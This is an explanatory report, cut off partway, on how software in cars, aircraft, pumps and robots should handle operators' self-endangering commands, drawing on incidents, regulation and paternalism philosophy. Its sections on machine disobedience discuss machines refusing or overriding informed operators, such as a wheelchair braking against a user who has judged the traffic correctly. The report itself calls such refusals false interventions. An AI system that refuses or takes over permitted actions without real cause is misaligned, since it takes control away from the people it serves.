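# How an AI controlling physical systems should respond to an operator's self-endangering command

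## What a self-endangering command is, and how a machine can respond

Many machines that move, cut, heat or dose now contain software that can decline or change an order from the person using them. A car can brake against its driver's wishes, an airliner can limit how steeply its pilot climbs, and an insulin pump can cap a dose. Most orders are safe and need no intervention. A self-endangering command is one that would injure or kill the person who gives it. Such a command is difficult to handle because the machine may obey, warn, hold back or act in the person's place, and any of these responses can cause the injury.

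The operator is the person giving commands to the machine at that moment: a driver, a pilot, a pump user, a plant worker, or a passenger who tells a driverless car where to go. A self-endangering command is an order whose execution would put the operator at serious risk, whether or not the operator knows or intends it. It need not be spoken. A foot on the accelerator is a command, and so is a hand on a control stick. Four invented examples:

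- A driver tells the car to overtake a lorry while a van, which the driver has not seen, approaches in the other lane.
- A pilot in cloud keeps pulling the nose up although the aircraft is already so slow that the wings are about to lose their lift.
- A pump user with diabetes forgets having taken insulin for lunch and asks for the same dose again.
- A plant worker reaches into a jammed mixer and, with the free hand, presses the start button to loosen the blades.

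### Four situations behind the same command

Nothing in these orders reveals why the operator gave them, and the right response depends heavily on why.

Sometimes a command seems dangerous only because the machine misunderstood it. Spoken commands are easy to misunderstand. *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that misheard words or transcription errors can change a driving instruction from what the passenger meant without the passenger noticing. Warning the operator about the danger helps little in this case, because they didn't ask for anything dangerous, so the machine has to find out what they wanted.

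In other cases the machine understands the command correctly, but the operator is mistaken or uninformed. The overtaking driver is unaware of the van, and the pump user is unaware of the earlier dose. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) gives a similar example, in which a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up from behind. Giving the operator the missing information corrects the mistake if it arrives in time and the operator believes it.

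An incapacitated operator is unconscious, asleep, or too confused to judge. Some still give commands, as an insulin pump user with very low blood sugar may. Often, though, the operator gives no new command and the last one stays in effect, as when a foot stays on the pedal. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish a missing action, such as failing to brake when the car ahead slows sharply, from a wrong one. A machine that only checks incoming commands will never react to a missing one.

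A machine also has to infer incapacity, and it can be wrong. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Garmin's Autoland, a fixed-rule emergency system that lands an aircraft without a pilot, landed it near Denver in the system's first real emergency. According to The Air Current, Autoland starts when someone presses a button or automatically after a prolonged emergency descent, and it apparently started automatically that day. Its automated messages reported an incapacitated pilot, but both pilots were conscious, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they chose to leave the system in control. The error did no harm. A long automatic descent is some evidence that the crew is unconscious, but it can also happen with two alert pilots in oxygen masks.

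The remaining operators understand the danger and mean the order. Some accept a risk to achieve something else, like a driver who takes a flooded road to reach a hospital. Others intend to injure themselves. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes requests in a care home that come close to each case. A resident asks a service robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes, which looks like accepted risk. A resident with a mental condition asks for a knife in the dining room, probably for lunch but just possibly for self-harm. Refusing and explaining why may be enough for the smoker. Someone who intends self-harm needs help from other people, because withholding the knife does not remove the danger.

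Philosophers draw a related distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism means interfering with people for their own good only when their choice is uninformed, mistaken or not voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* retells John Stuart Mill's example of a stranger about to cross a damaged bridge. Under soft paternalism, someone may hold the stranger back long enough to learn whether the stranger knows about the damage. Hard paternalism means interfering for people's own good even when their choice is informed and voluntary, so someone may keep the stranger off the bridge even if the stranger knows about the damage.

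Ignoring what the operator knows leads to contradictory rules. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users should be able to force a machine to carry out an order that is unsafe only for themselves, but not one that is unsafe for others, who cannot consent to the risk. Yet it denies that power to a blind person who tells a robot guide dog to go just as a driver runs a red light. Both verdicts are sensible, and they are consistent if the first rule is meant for people who know what they are risking, because the blind person does not know about the car.

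### Responses in rising order of interference

The lane change that Inagaki and Sheridan describe can illustrate all five responses. The driver begins to steer left, and the machine's sensors indicate that a faster car is coming up in that lane. The right-hand column covers the case where the sensors are wrong and the lane is clear.

| Response | What the machine does | What the driver can still do | Cost if the lane was clear |
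|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Lets the car move left | Anything | None |
| Warn | Sounds an alarm and leaves the steering free | Carry on at once | Annoyance, and less trust in the next alarm |
| Ask for confirmation | Holds the order until the driver answers | Carry on after answering | Lost seconds |
| Limit or refuse | Stiffens the wheel, delays the move or ignores the steering | Push harder against a soft limit; nothing against a hard one | Extra effort, or a lost chance to change lanes |
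| Take over | Steers or brakes in the driver's place | Take control back, if the design allows it | A sudden manoeuvre that may surprise traffic behind |

A machine can ask for confirmation to check that it understood the command or that the operator knows the command is dangerous, and a designer can easily build the wrong check. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi assistant that turns every request into one of three instructions (drive faster, drive more carefully, stop) and asks the passenger whether it has the instruction right before the car acts. This catches misunderstandings, but a passenger who wrongly believes that going faster is safe will truthfully answer yes unless the question mentions the danger.

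A moving machine that refuses a command always does something else instead. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) shows a simulated car told to keep to 8 metres per second and turn left without stopping. Partway through, that speed would have caused a collision with a vehicle ahead, so the driving model dropped the instruction and went straight on. The car avoided the crash but ended up on the wrong road.

A hard limit is one the operator cannot exceed while the protection is working normally. With a soft limit, the machine resists or warns, but the operator can exceed the limit by insisting. Inagaki and Sheridan make the same distinction for steering, where hard protection makes the computer ignore the driver's input for a while and soft protection only makes the wheel stiffer. Among airliner makers, Airbus favours hard limits and Boeing favours soft ones.

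The rows are ordered by how much of the command each response preserves, but that order is a poor guide to how much people will resent the response. People seem to mind a machine that stops them more than one that does something they failed to do. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan report, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a computer that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, even though the experimenters had made sure it never misjudged the traffic.

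*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses "override" for a machine overriding a human's command, while Slavkovik and colleagues use it for a human overriding a machine's refusal, so this report defines its own terms. An intervention is any act by which the machine refuses, limits, delays or replaces the operator's command. Holding a command until the operator confirms it counts as an intervention, but a warning alone does not. A takeover is an intervention in which the machine itself steers, brakes, flies or shuts down in place of the operator. A false intervention is one against a command that was safe or necessary. Operators overrule the machine when they insist on a command after it has intervened, for instance by forcing round a steering wheel that the machine has stiffened. They bypass a protection when they disable it so that it cannot intervene, for instance by taping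 down the switch that senses an open guard.

The table has no row for notifying someone else because notification doesn't change the command. A pump can deliver or withhold a dose with or without alerting a relative. When Autoland took over the King Air and broadcast messages about its pilots, only the messages were wrong. Notification reduces the operator's privacy, while intervention reduces their control, so a designer has to justify each separately. Help also takes time to arrive after an alert. A nurse may reach a pump user in time, but nobody can reach a driver in the second before a collision.

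### When doing nothing is dangerous

When a machine controls a physical system, refusing a command can itself cause harm. Unlike a document in a word processor, the physical situation may keep changing after the refusal. An aircraft that refuses to climb may fly into the hill the pilot was trying to clear. A pump that refuses to deliver insulin leaves a user with dangerously high blood sugar untreated, and a car that stops in a live lane may be hit by the vehicle behind.

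Designers therefore use the term "safe state" for the least dangerous condition the machine can reach unaided. For automated vehicles the usual term is "minimal risk condition", which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when the trip cannot continue. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* suggests the hard shoulder for a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, and an immediate halt for a slow urban shuttle whose forward laser sensor is damaged. An article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes a range of stopping places, from an active lane of traffic, through shoulders of different widths and a parking lot, to the front of a hospital emergency department. Where the vehicle stops could determine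 whether an operator who has just collapsed survives.

Regulators have not settled this either. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a submission by the engineering society to the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, observes that the text under discussion does not define an unsafe place and would not require a report when a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition in one. Under that text, such a stop would count as a success.

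The time available also limits how a machine can respond. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, replayed recorded traffic from a Californian freeway and had a simulated passenger request a change to the left lane, where another car was already approaching at 18 metres per second. A driving agent that obeyed at once crashed 0.95 seconds later. Their own agent, Jev-AD, waited 1.5 seconds and then moved left safely. Only the timing made the request dangerous, so a short delay still gave the passenger the lane change they had asked for. No passenger could have heard, understood and answered a question in 0.95 seconds, so a machine that needs to ask one must first delay carrying out the order.

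Some devices allow more time. An insulin pump user can spend a minute on a confirmation screen without harm. But insulin cannot be removed once the pump has delivered it, so the machine has to intervene before delivery.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Two kinds of software carry out these responses, and they fail in different ways. The first kind, fixed-rule protection, compares a measurement with a limit that engineers chose in advance. An interlock, which blocks an action until a stated safe condition holds, keeps the mixer from starting while its guard is open. Envelope protection, the flight control functions that keep an aircraft within set limits of speed, attitude and load, works on the same principle with more measurements. Neither requires information about what the operator wants. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly and easily explain why it refused a command. But it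 covers only the situations that somebody thought to list, so it is not very robust, as Slavkovik and colleagues remark of machines that refuse a pre-defined set of commands.

A learned model gets its behaviour from training data and can interpret a sentence or street scene that no engineer foresaw, which also makes its output harder to predict. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a driving model's planned path varied with the phrasing and clarity of the passenger's instruction. An interlock is unaffected by either because it doesn't process the words.

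A machine controlled by a learned model may not respond to orders at all. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models twice in the same simulated scene, changing only the instruction, for example from "turn left" to "go straight", where both were safe. In 93.2% of the runs where a model did as asked, it did not succeed when given the other instruction. A model that always turns left will look obedient whenever someone asks for a left turn. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, one model, Alpamayo 1.5, had a perfect safety score but did not follow both instructions in any pair. When such a car fails to carry out a dangerous order, an assessor cannot conclude that it refused, because it may have done what it would have done without the order.

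Many newer designs put fixed rules around a learned model. In Jev-AD, a learned model first estimates the probability that a command explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The system refuses the command if the probability is 0.8 or above, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2, the system executes the command, provided the request concerns driving. This check suits an order like "Ram into the car next to us". A request to move left passes because its wording is harmless. Its danger appears only in a second step, when another learned model predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next two seconds.

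The decision model then receives an instruction to avoid any action with a predicted collision or near-collision if a safe one exists. Qu and colleagues call this "an instruction, not a hard filter". In simulated merging, the model followed it in 98.7% of the decisions where a safe option existed. It lapsed in about one in 77 of these decisions, and the car decides twice a second. Engineers could prevent these lapses with a fixed rule that deletes the unsafe options before the model chooses. But the rule would still depend on the predictions, which identified 93% of the dangerous actions in recorded freeway traffic, so it would miss the other 7%.

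## Finding out what the operator meant

On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver on a Chinese highway told the voice assistant in a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric crossover, to turn off all the reading lights. The assistant turned off the headlights, and the car hit a roadside barrier. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, cites a dashcam recording of the crash and confirmation from Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co sales executive. The occupants seem to be talking normally just after the impact. The driver's request was harmless and became dangerous only because the software misinterpreted it.

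Lynk & Co had an update ready by the next evening. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026), drivers can now turn off the headlights of a moving car only by hand. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported tests in which the Deepal S05 and cars from Zeekr, a brand related to Lynk & Co, also obeyed "turn off all lights". A Tesla told the driver to park first, and Xiaomi's cars accepted the order only in Park. Zeekr then changed its software as well, according to Huang's Chinese news article on faulty voice assistants, *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后* (2026).

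Zeekr upgraded how its software interprets vague commands about lights, so safety still depends on the software recognising every vague phrase a driver might use. Lynk & Co's fixed rule seems the better repair for this function, because it prevents any spoken command from switching off the headlights while the car is moving, however the software interprets it. Drivers lose very little, since hardly anyone needs to switch off the headlights by voice on a dark road.

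It also avoids a design mistake that owners of other electric cars found when they experimented after the crash. Ismail reports that most of the cars blocked an order to turn off the headlights, but some models obeyed vaguer orders to turn off all the lights. The makers had apparently checked only the wording of the order, so other wording could get past the check. A check on the action itself, just before the car turns off the headlights, covers every phrasing, including phrases the software misheard.

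Chinese regulators were already moving some functions back to buttons before the crash. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) dates a draft national standard on physical controls to 12 February, thirteen days earlier. Huang counts 19 controls that the draft would make physical, including gear selection, lights and wipers. Huang also describes a driver of a hired car in Hainan who shouted repeatedly at the assistant to close the sunroof in heavy rain, and finally closed it by hand when nothing happened. An engineer explained that rain, wind and road noise can drown out a voice and that damp can affect microphones in the roof. Voice control may therefore work worst in bad weather, when a quick response is most useful.

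Buttons cannot replace every spoken order, though. Huang cites an industry count showing that about 85% of new cars in China had voice control in 2025. A household robot may have no button for most of what people ask it to do. Such a machine has to check whether the order it heard makes sense.

### Five tests for a single order

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who programmed talking robots at Tufts University, describe such a check in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*. They borrowed the idea of felicity conditions from linguistics, meaning the circumstances that determine whether someone can and should do something. Their robot checks five of these before it obeys. The right-hand column below applies them to the Lynk & Co car, assuming it has registered an order to turn off the headlights.

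| Test | Question | Answer for the Lynk & Co car |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the machine know how to do it? | Yes |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to do it? | Yes |
| Timing | Can it do it right now? | Yes |
| Social role | Does its relationship to this person oblige it to? | Yes, the order came from the driver |
| Permissibility | Is it free of needless damage and broken norms? | No, because the car is on a highway at night |

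Only the last of the five tests would have stopped the order, provided the software used the car's speed and the darkness to work out what losing the headlights would do.

If a command fails the last test, that is also evidence that the machine misheard it. Drivers very rarely want to turn off their headlights while driving fast in the dark, and people often complain that voice assistants mishear them, so the driver probably asked for something else. The car should ask which lights the driver meant.

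Briggs and Scheutz tried their tests on a NAO, a humanoid robot 23 inches tall, standing on a table. It sat down and stood up when told to. When someone told it to walk forward at the table's edge, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. After the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted the same order and walked off the edge into the person's arms.

The promise supplied a fact that the sonar could not detect, and a machine should be able to use such facts. But the robot could not check it. Briggs and Scheutz call their robot credulous and point out that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. An honest but mistaken operator could mislead it just as easily.

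If the machine objects and the operator withdraws the order, that doesn't prove the order was a mistake. The operator may have given in just because insisting had become unpleasant. In a second experiment, Briggs and Scheutz asked adults to order a robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which the robot had just finished building with a show of pride. In one group the robot obeyed every order, and everybody had that tower knocked down. In the other group the robot protested more each time, eventually kneeling and making a sobbing noise, and 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. Nobody was in danger, and the protests gave no safety reason to stop.

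The five tests also leave a gap, as one of Briggs and Scheutz's own examples shows. A household robot is carrying olive oil from the kitchen to the dining table for its owner's salad. The distracted owner tells it to pour, not realising that the robot is still in the kitchen, and it pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. The command passes four of the tests, because the robot knows how to pour, is able to, can do so at once, and has the order from its owner. The fifth test, permissibility, helps only if the robot has information about what oil does on a hot stove. A robot that kept track of what the oil was for would not need that information, because the oil was meant for a salad in another room.

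### Recognising the plan behind the order

*Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) proposes that guide robots practise the "intelligent disobedience" that trainers teach guide dogs. A guide dog normally follows its handler's orders but will not step forward when it perceives a vehicle nearby. The proposed process for robots has five steps and takes the operator's purpose into account. Suppose a blind handler is standing at a kerb, wants to reach a pharmacy across the road, and says "forward" while a car is approaching.

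1. Standing goals. The robot has goals that apply on every trip, above all keeping the handler safe.
2. Immediate goals. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, which is to get to the pharmacy.
3. Plan recognition. It infers how the handler intends to get there: by walking straight across, now, probably in the belief that the road is clear.
4. Consistency check. It compares that plan with both sets of goals. Crossing now would put the handler in front of the car, which conflicts with the standing goal and would not get anyone to the pharmacy either.
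5. Mediation. It picks a response. It can stay at the kerb and explain that a car is coming, offer to cross once the car has passed, or suggest a different crossing. If the handler insists while the car is still close, it refuses to move.

Briggs and Scheutz's tests would probably stop this order too. The third step matters more in a case that Mirsky describes, in which the handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but is on a route to a crossing the handler cannot safely use. Checking that order alone would not reveal the danger. A robot that has recognised the route can propose another one to the same destination well before the crossing, while nobody is in danger and there is time to talk.

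The robot is also most likely to go wrong in plan recognition. The handler may have said "forward" to reach the door of a taxi parked at the kerb, and if the robot infers that the handler wants to cross the road, it will refuse a safe step. It can safely ask, because they are standing on the pavement and can wait there. Mirsky and Stone propose a design but do not measure how often any of its steps fails.

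Their wheelchair example is harder to defend than the guide dog. They hold that a semi-autonomous wheelchair crossing a congested road should slow down or brake even if crossing poses no immediate danger and the user keeps pressing for more speed. If the user has seen the traffic and judged it correctly, braking is a false intervention. The consistency check can find a conflict between a plan and a goal, but if the operator has noticed it too and accepts it, the machine needs another reason to interfere.

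Besides refusing to cross, a guide dog will pull its handler away from an obstacle, briefly controlling where both of them go. Mirsky treats this takeover as a higher level of autonomy than refusal. Both behaviours need some follow-up, which the five steps leave out. Mirsky and Stone compare their process with a broader one for "AI rebel agents" by Alexandra Coman and David Aha, which has a separate stage for what follows the disobedience. They accept that a guide robot needs something similar, since it has to change the route in a way the handler can understand and accept. Otherwise, a blind person who is counting turns could get lost.

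### Pressing the wrong pedal

A driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake gives the clearest kind of mistaken command, because the car receives the opposite of what the driver wants, and there are no words to misinterpret or larger plan to work out. The driver may not realise the mistake, and someone who believes their foot is on the brake will tend to press the accelerator harder when the car fails to slow. Persistence usually suggests that an operator means a command, but here it may be part of the error.

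The car has to infer the mistake from the circumstances. Drivers normally press the accelerator suddenly and deeply when joining a busy road, and a wall a short distance ahead is normal in any car park. But a driver parking in front of a wall usually presses gently, so the combination suggests a mistake. A pedal-error system therefore checks for an abrupt press at very low speed together with an obstacle in the direction of travel. It can do this with fixed limits, without a learned model of the driver.

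According to EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, such a system may then warn the driver, reduce or cut the power, brake, and hold the car still once it has stopped. Some systems work only forwards or only in reverse, and they differ in how well they detect walls, vehicles, pedestrians and narrow objects. Automatic emergency braking may use the same sensors and brakes, but it generally responds to an imminent collision on the road, whereas pedal-error control responds to abnormal acceleration from low speed.

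Japan has led the effort to regulate these systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a Japanese expert proposed common requirements to a United Nations working group in September 2022, drawing on Japanese statistics about drivers aged 75 and above. This led to UN Regulation No. 175, on "Acceleration Control for Pedal Error", which sets the rules for approving vehicles with this function. The United Nations treaty record (2024) dates the regulation to 13 November 2024 and its entry into force to 23 June 2025, and lists 59 parties.

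EVKX reports that amendments in 2025 extended the regulation to sudden acceleration in a vehicle that is already moving. The driver's intent is harder to infer then, since there are more good reasons to press the accelerator hard, such as overtaking or getting out of another vehicle's way. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* (2026) lists a May 2026 meeting on a global technical regulation, with Korean research on the agenda.

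A test method published by BSI simulates a driver pressing the accelerator by mistake when the car is stationary. The car accelerates in a straight line, forwards or in reverse, and the tester assesses how well it avoids or softens a collision with another car. The method applies only to light vehicles, excluding lorries and motorcycles. Testing whether the car can tell a mistake from an intended command would also require cases where the driver means to accelerate hard near an obstacle, perhaps to climb a kerb or a steep garage ramp, because cutting the power then would be a false intervention.

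### Detecting distraction, sleep and alcohol

A pedal error lasts seconds, but a drunk or half-asleep driver may give unreliable commands, or fail to give necessary ones, for an hour. The machine therefore has to assess the driver's condition as well as the commands.

Distraction is relatively easy to define, since a camera can measure where a driver is looking. Kresak (2026) reports in *European Cars Now Must Track Drivers’ Eye Movements In Name Of Safety* that the European Union has required distraction warnings in new vehicles since 7 July 2026. Martin Krantz, chief executive of the supplier Smart Eye, explains in the article that his company's software estimates what the driver is looking at and times the glance. A driver may look at the speedometer or the navigation screen for a limited time, perhaps two seconds, depending on speed. Looking at a phone can set off a warning at once.

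The software may misjudge the direction of a glance, or the time limit may be wrong for the road. Krantz calls the tracking's accuracy "quite high", which is a supplier's opinion, not a measured error rate. Even perfect tracking would miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

The same cameras can detect drooping eyelids or a dropping head. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, finds that most camera systems in cars are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention and sudden sickness. Few are meant to detect alcohol impairment, though the agency had recently identified one announcement of a camera system for production vehicles that would do so.

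Alcohol is harder to detect because a drunk driver may be awake and facing forwards. Engineers can measure the alcohol itself, either in the driver's breath or through the skin with a light-based touch sensor. They can also infer impairment from its effects, such as unusual glances, changes in the face, or weaving within the lane.

Each approach measures something slightly different from what the car needs to determine. A breath or touch sensor estimates how much alcohol the driver has absorbed, but it doesn't measure how badly that person is driving, and it misses drugs and exhaustion. Cameras and steering data could reveal impairment from any cause, but a sober driver who is tired, ill or fighting a crosswind may produce similar signs. Combining the two would help with some of these cases but would add more equipment that can fail.

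NHTSA says neither approach is accurate enough yet. In two reviews published in 2024, it found no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, meaning without any action by the people in the car. Several American states have tested breath sensors in their own vehicles, but the driver has to direct a breath at them. NHTSA considers the error rate of current technology unacceptably high around the legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. The car must stop a driver just above that limit and allow one just below it to drive, even though the two will probably look and drive much alike.

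NHTSA has not decided how accurate a system must be. It uses 99.9% as an example and says it knows of no technology whose makers claim to come close to that. People make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year on American roads, and NHTSA expects that even 99.9% accuracy would produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually, wrongly flagging some sober drivers and missing some drunk ones. That looks like an underestimate, since one error per thousand trips would be 227 million a year.

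Regulators also need a way to test these systems. A US safety standard must include an objective test, so that manufacturers can be certain in advance whether a car will pass. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that simulates a drunk person's breath, and it is exploring an equivalent for touch sensors. Camera systems would need different test tools, because they respond to how a drunk person looks and steers.

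### The American rule on impaired drivers

These problems have delayed the most ambitious law on the subject. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 15 November 2021, Congress gave the Department of Transportation three years to require impaired-driving prevention technology in new passenger vehicles. The technology must passively monitor the driver's performance for impairment, passively detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects a problem, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation", so a warning alone would not comply.

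The deadline passed in November 2024 without a rule. The act allows an extension of up to three years, with annual reports to Congress on the reasons. As a first step, NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 separate comments. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reported that, as of 24 October 2026, the agency had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule. In its February report, the agency committed to issuing one but gave no date.

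Congress is divided. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment that would have ended the mandate, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*. Opponents tried again through the budget, and in June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transport funding bill that would block money for developing the rule, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reports. The bill still had to go to the full House. Under the amendment, the Secretary of Transportation "may study" the technology instead, according to Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), a campaign group that opposed the change.

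MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully implemented. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in American crashes that involved a driver at or over the legal alcohol limit, so the law would have to prevent about four in five of them. Nearly every car on the road would need the technology, and it would have to detect nearly every drunk driver, which no existing system can do.

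NHTSA thinks that keeping a car parked is likely to work if the system detects alcohol before the driver sets off, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences.

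## Deciding whether the operator may take the risk

If the machine has interpreted the order correctly, and the operator is awake, sober and aware of the danger but still wants to go ahead, another warning would give the operator no new information. The machine's designers have to decide whether an adult is entitled to take that risk.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question with laws and bystanders in mind. John Stuart Mill, Joel Feinberg and Gerald Dworkin give answers specific enough to apply to a machine, but they disagree about whether an informed adult may take the risk.

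### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that seizing a traveller who is about to cross the damaged bridge, when there is no time to warn them, doesn't really infringe their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the traveller does not desire to fall into the river.

But he adds that when harm is possible but not certain, only the traveller can judge whether the reason for crossing is worth the risk. Other people, he says, should then only give a warning, unless the traveller is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

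Mill would approve of a powered wheelchair stopping at the top of a steep grass bank because its user seems not to have noticed the slope. If the user then looks at the bank, decides it is manageable and pushes the joystick forward again, Mill would have the chair go down. Machines nearly always estimate a probability of harm, so his rule for uncertain dangers will apply to most of the orders they receive.

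### How voluntary a choice has to be

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) develops Mill's exceptions into a theory of voluntary choice. A choice is perfectly voluntary if the chooser is competent, nobody is coercing or manipulating them, and they are not mistaken about the facts or the likely consequences. They must also be free of anything that temporarily distorts judgement, such as exhaustion, rage, drink, pain or severe time pressure.

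Hardly any real choice meets this standard, as Feinberg admits. A driver who is tired and late for work fails it on both counts, so a machine that applied it could refuse almost anything. Feinberg therefore asks whether a choice is voluntary enough, with a threshold that rises with the size and probability of the harm, and rises further if the harm is irrevocable. Someone who mistakes cherry jam for strawberry needs at most to be told, but someone pouring arsenic on their eggs should be stopped until it is clear that they know what it is.

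The threshold does not rise just because the operator's reason seems poor. If it did, the machine's designers would be deciding for the operator what is worth a risk. But if the operator doesn't know of a safer way to reach the same goal, the choice is less voluntary than it looked, so the machine should mention the alternative. An operator who hears about it and still prefers the dangerous way may proceed. Feinberg makes an exception if the preference is so bizarre that it suggests mental illness, though he requires independent evidence of illness before anyone keeps interfering.

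The decision is harder when the operator disputes the facts. Feinberg imagines a pedestrian who reads the warning sign at the bridge, calls it a lie and starts across. He would permit force to stop the pedestrian, who thinks the bridge is sound and so hasn't chosen to fall from a broken one. But Feinberg also imagines Dr Brink, a scientist who has spent ten years designing a pair of wings and wants to test them by jumping, although most of his colleagues think they will fail. Feinberg thinks Brink has the right to make his own mistake, because nobody knows for certain whether the wings will work.

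Interfering with someone who disputes the facts is therefore justified only if the person interfering knows them. A machine with a substantial false-alarm rate is often closer to Brink's sceptical colleagues than to an officer at a bridge known to be unsafe. The machine also needs to distinguish an operator who accepts the danger from one who doesn't believe in it, even though both may press the same "continue" button.

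Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and his argument transfers imperfectly to machines. A machine does not imprison or condemn anyone, so its interventions are milder than a criminal ban. But a hard limit on speed makes speeding physically impossible, which a law against speeding does not. Arneson points out in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg also accepted some paternalism outside criminal law, such as taxing cigarettes to discourage smoking.

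### The case for stopping an informed adult

In an essay also called *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (1971) argues that Mill's ban on paternalism is too absolute. People know they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or confused, so they could rationally agree in advance to limited restrictions on their future choices. Dworkin calls such agreements "social insurance policies". His model is Odysseus, who knew what the Sirens' singing would do to him and so told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him.

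Dworkin thinks rational people would accept such restrictions in three kinds of case:

- Some choices are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible. His example is taking an addictive drug that could destroy the ability to make reasoned choices later.
- People make some choices under extreme pressure. For suicide he suggests an enforced waiting period instead of an absolute ban.
- Sometimes people misjudge a danger or fail to act on what they know. A smoker may want to stop but lack the willpower. Dworkin confesses that he leaves his own seat belt undone, although he knows the statistics, because he doesn't feel the risk.

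He does not extend this to every dangerous activity. Wearing a seat belt barely inconveniences a driver and leaves the driving unchanged, whereas a ban on mountain-climbing could take away something central to a climber's life. He also puts a heavy burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, and requires them to choose the least restrictive alternative even if it is expensive. By this reasoning, a car could require seat belts but should not refuse to take a climber to the mountain.

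Richard Arneson makes a stronger case for hard paternalism, although he once opposed it more strictly than Feinberg did. He observes that an infringement of any right can be large or small. A seat-belt rule takes away very little of a person's control over their own life, while a religious government that dictates almost every choice takes away nearly all of it. When the person would gain enormously and lose only a little control, Arneson considers it "fanaticism" to treat the right as absolute.

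A lone driver is on a mountain road where stones are falling. The car predicts that the rockfall will end within forty seconds, but the driver, who has seen the stones, tells it to go now. Waiting would delay the driver by up to forty seconds, while going now could be fatal. Death would also prevent the driver from making any later choices, so even someone who cares only about autonomy has a reason to make the car wait. Dworkin similarly argues that people would most readily consent to paternalism that protects their ability to make and carry out their own decisions.

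Feinberg replies to most of this. Because death is irrevocable, he would check more strictly that the choice is voluntary, but he would not take the choice away. He does not accept that weak-willed people act involuntarily, since most of us have knowingly done the convenient thing when we thought something else was better. He also doesn't think later regret justifies paternalism. As Arneson explains Feinberg's view, the present self has authority over the future one, so a young adult may choose to smoke knowing that older smokers tend to wish they had never started.

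The appeal to advance agreement is the weakest part of the paternalist case, except where somebody really did agree, as Odysseus did when he gave his order. The driver on the mountain road never agreed and is now objecting. If an imagined rational agreement can outweigh an actual refusal, it is hard to say where paternalism should stop. Feinberg mentions whiskey, cigarettes and fried food, and he shares the worry that the state could restrain people who volunteer for dangerous medical experiments.

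These replies are stronger against a lasting refusal than against a forty-second wait, which hardly affects anyone's plans. Machines also make mistakes, which is another reason to avoid lasting refusals. Dworkin quotes Mill's warning that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly and in the wrong place". A manufacturer that installs one rule in a million cars knows even less about each driver's reasons than a legislator or a neighbour does.

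A designer could reasonably conclude that brief delays and limits that barely inconvenience the operator may apply to everyone, including informed adults. A lasting refusal is justified only if there is real doubt that the choice is voluntary or if the choice endangers someone else. Limits that operators set for themselves need less justification. If a driver has asked the car never to start after a failed breath test, the car should refuse when the driver later fails one and orders it to start.

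### When other people share the risk

Few orders on a public road endanger only the person who gives them, and hardly anyone denies that a machine may protect bystanders. That justification does not depend on paternalism, but the Swedish debate on alcohol interlocks shows how easily people mix protecting bystanders with protecting the operator.

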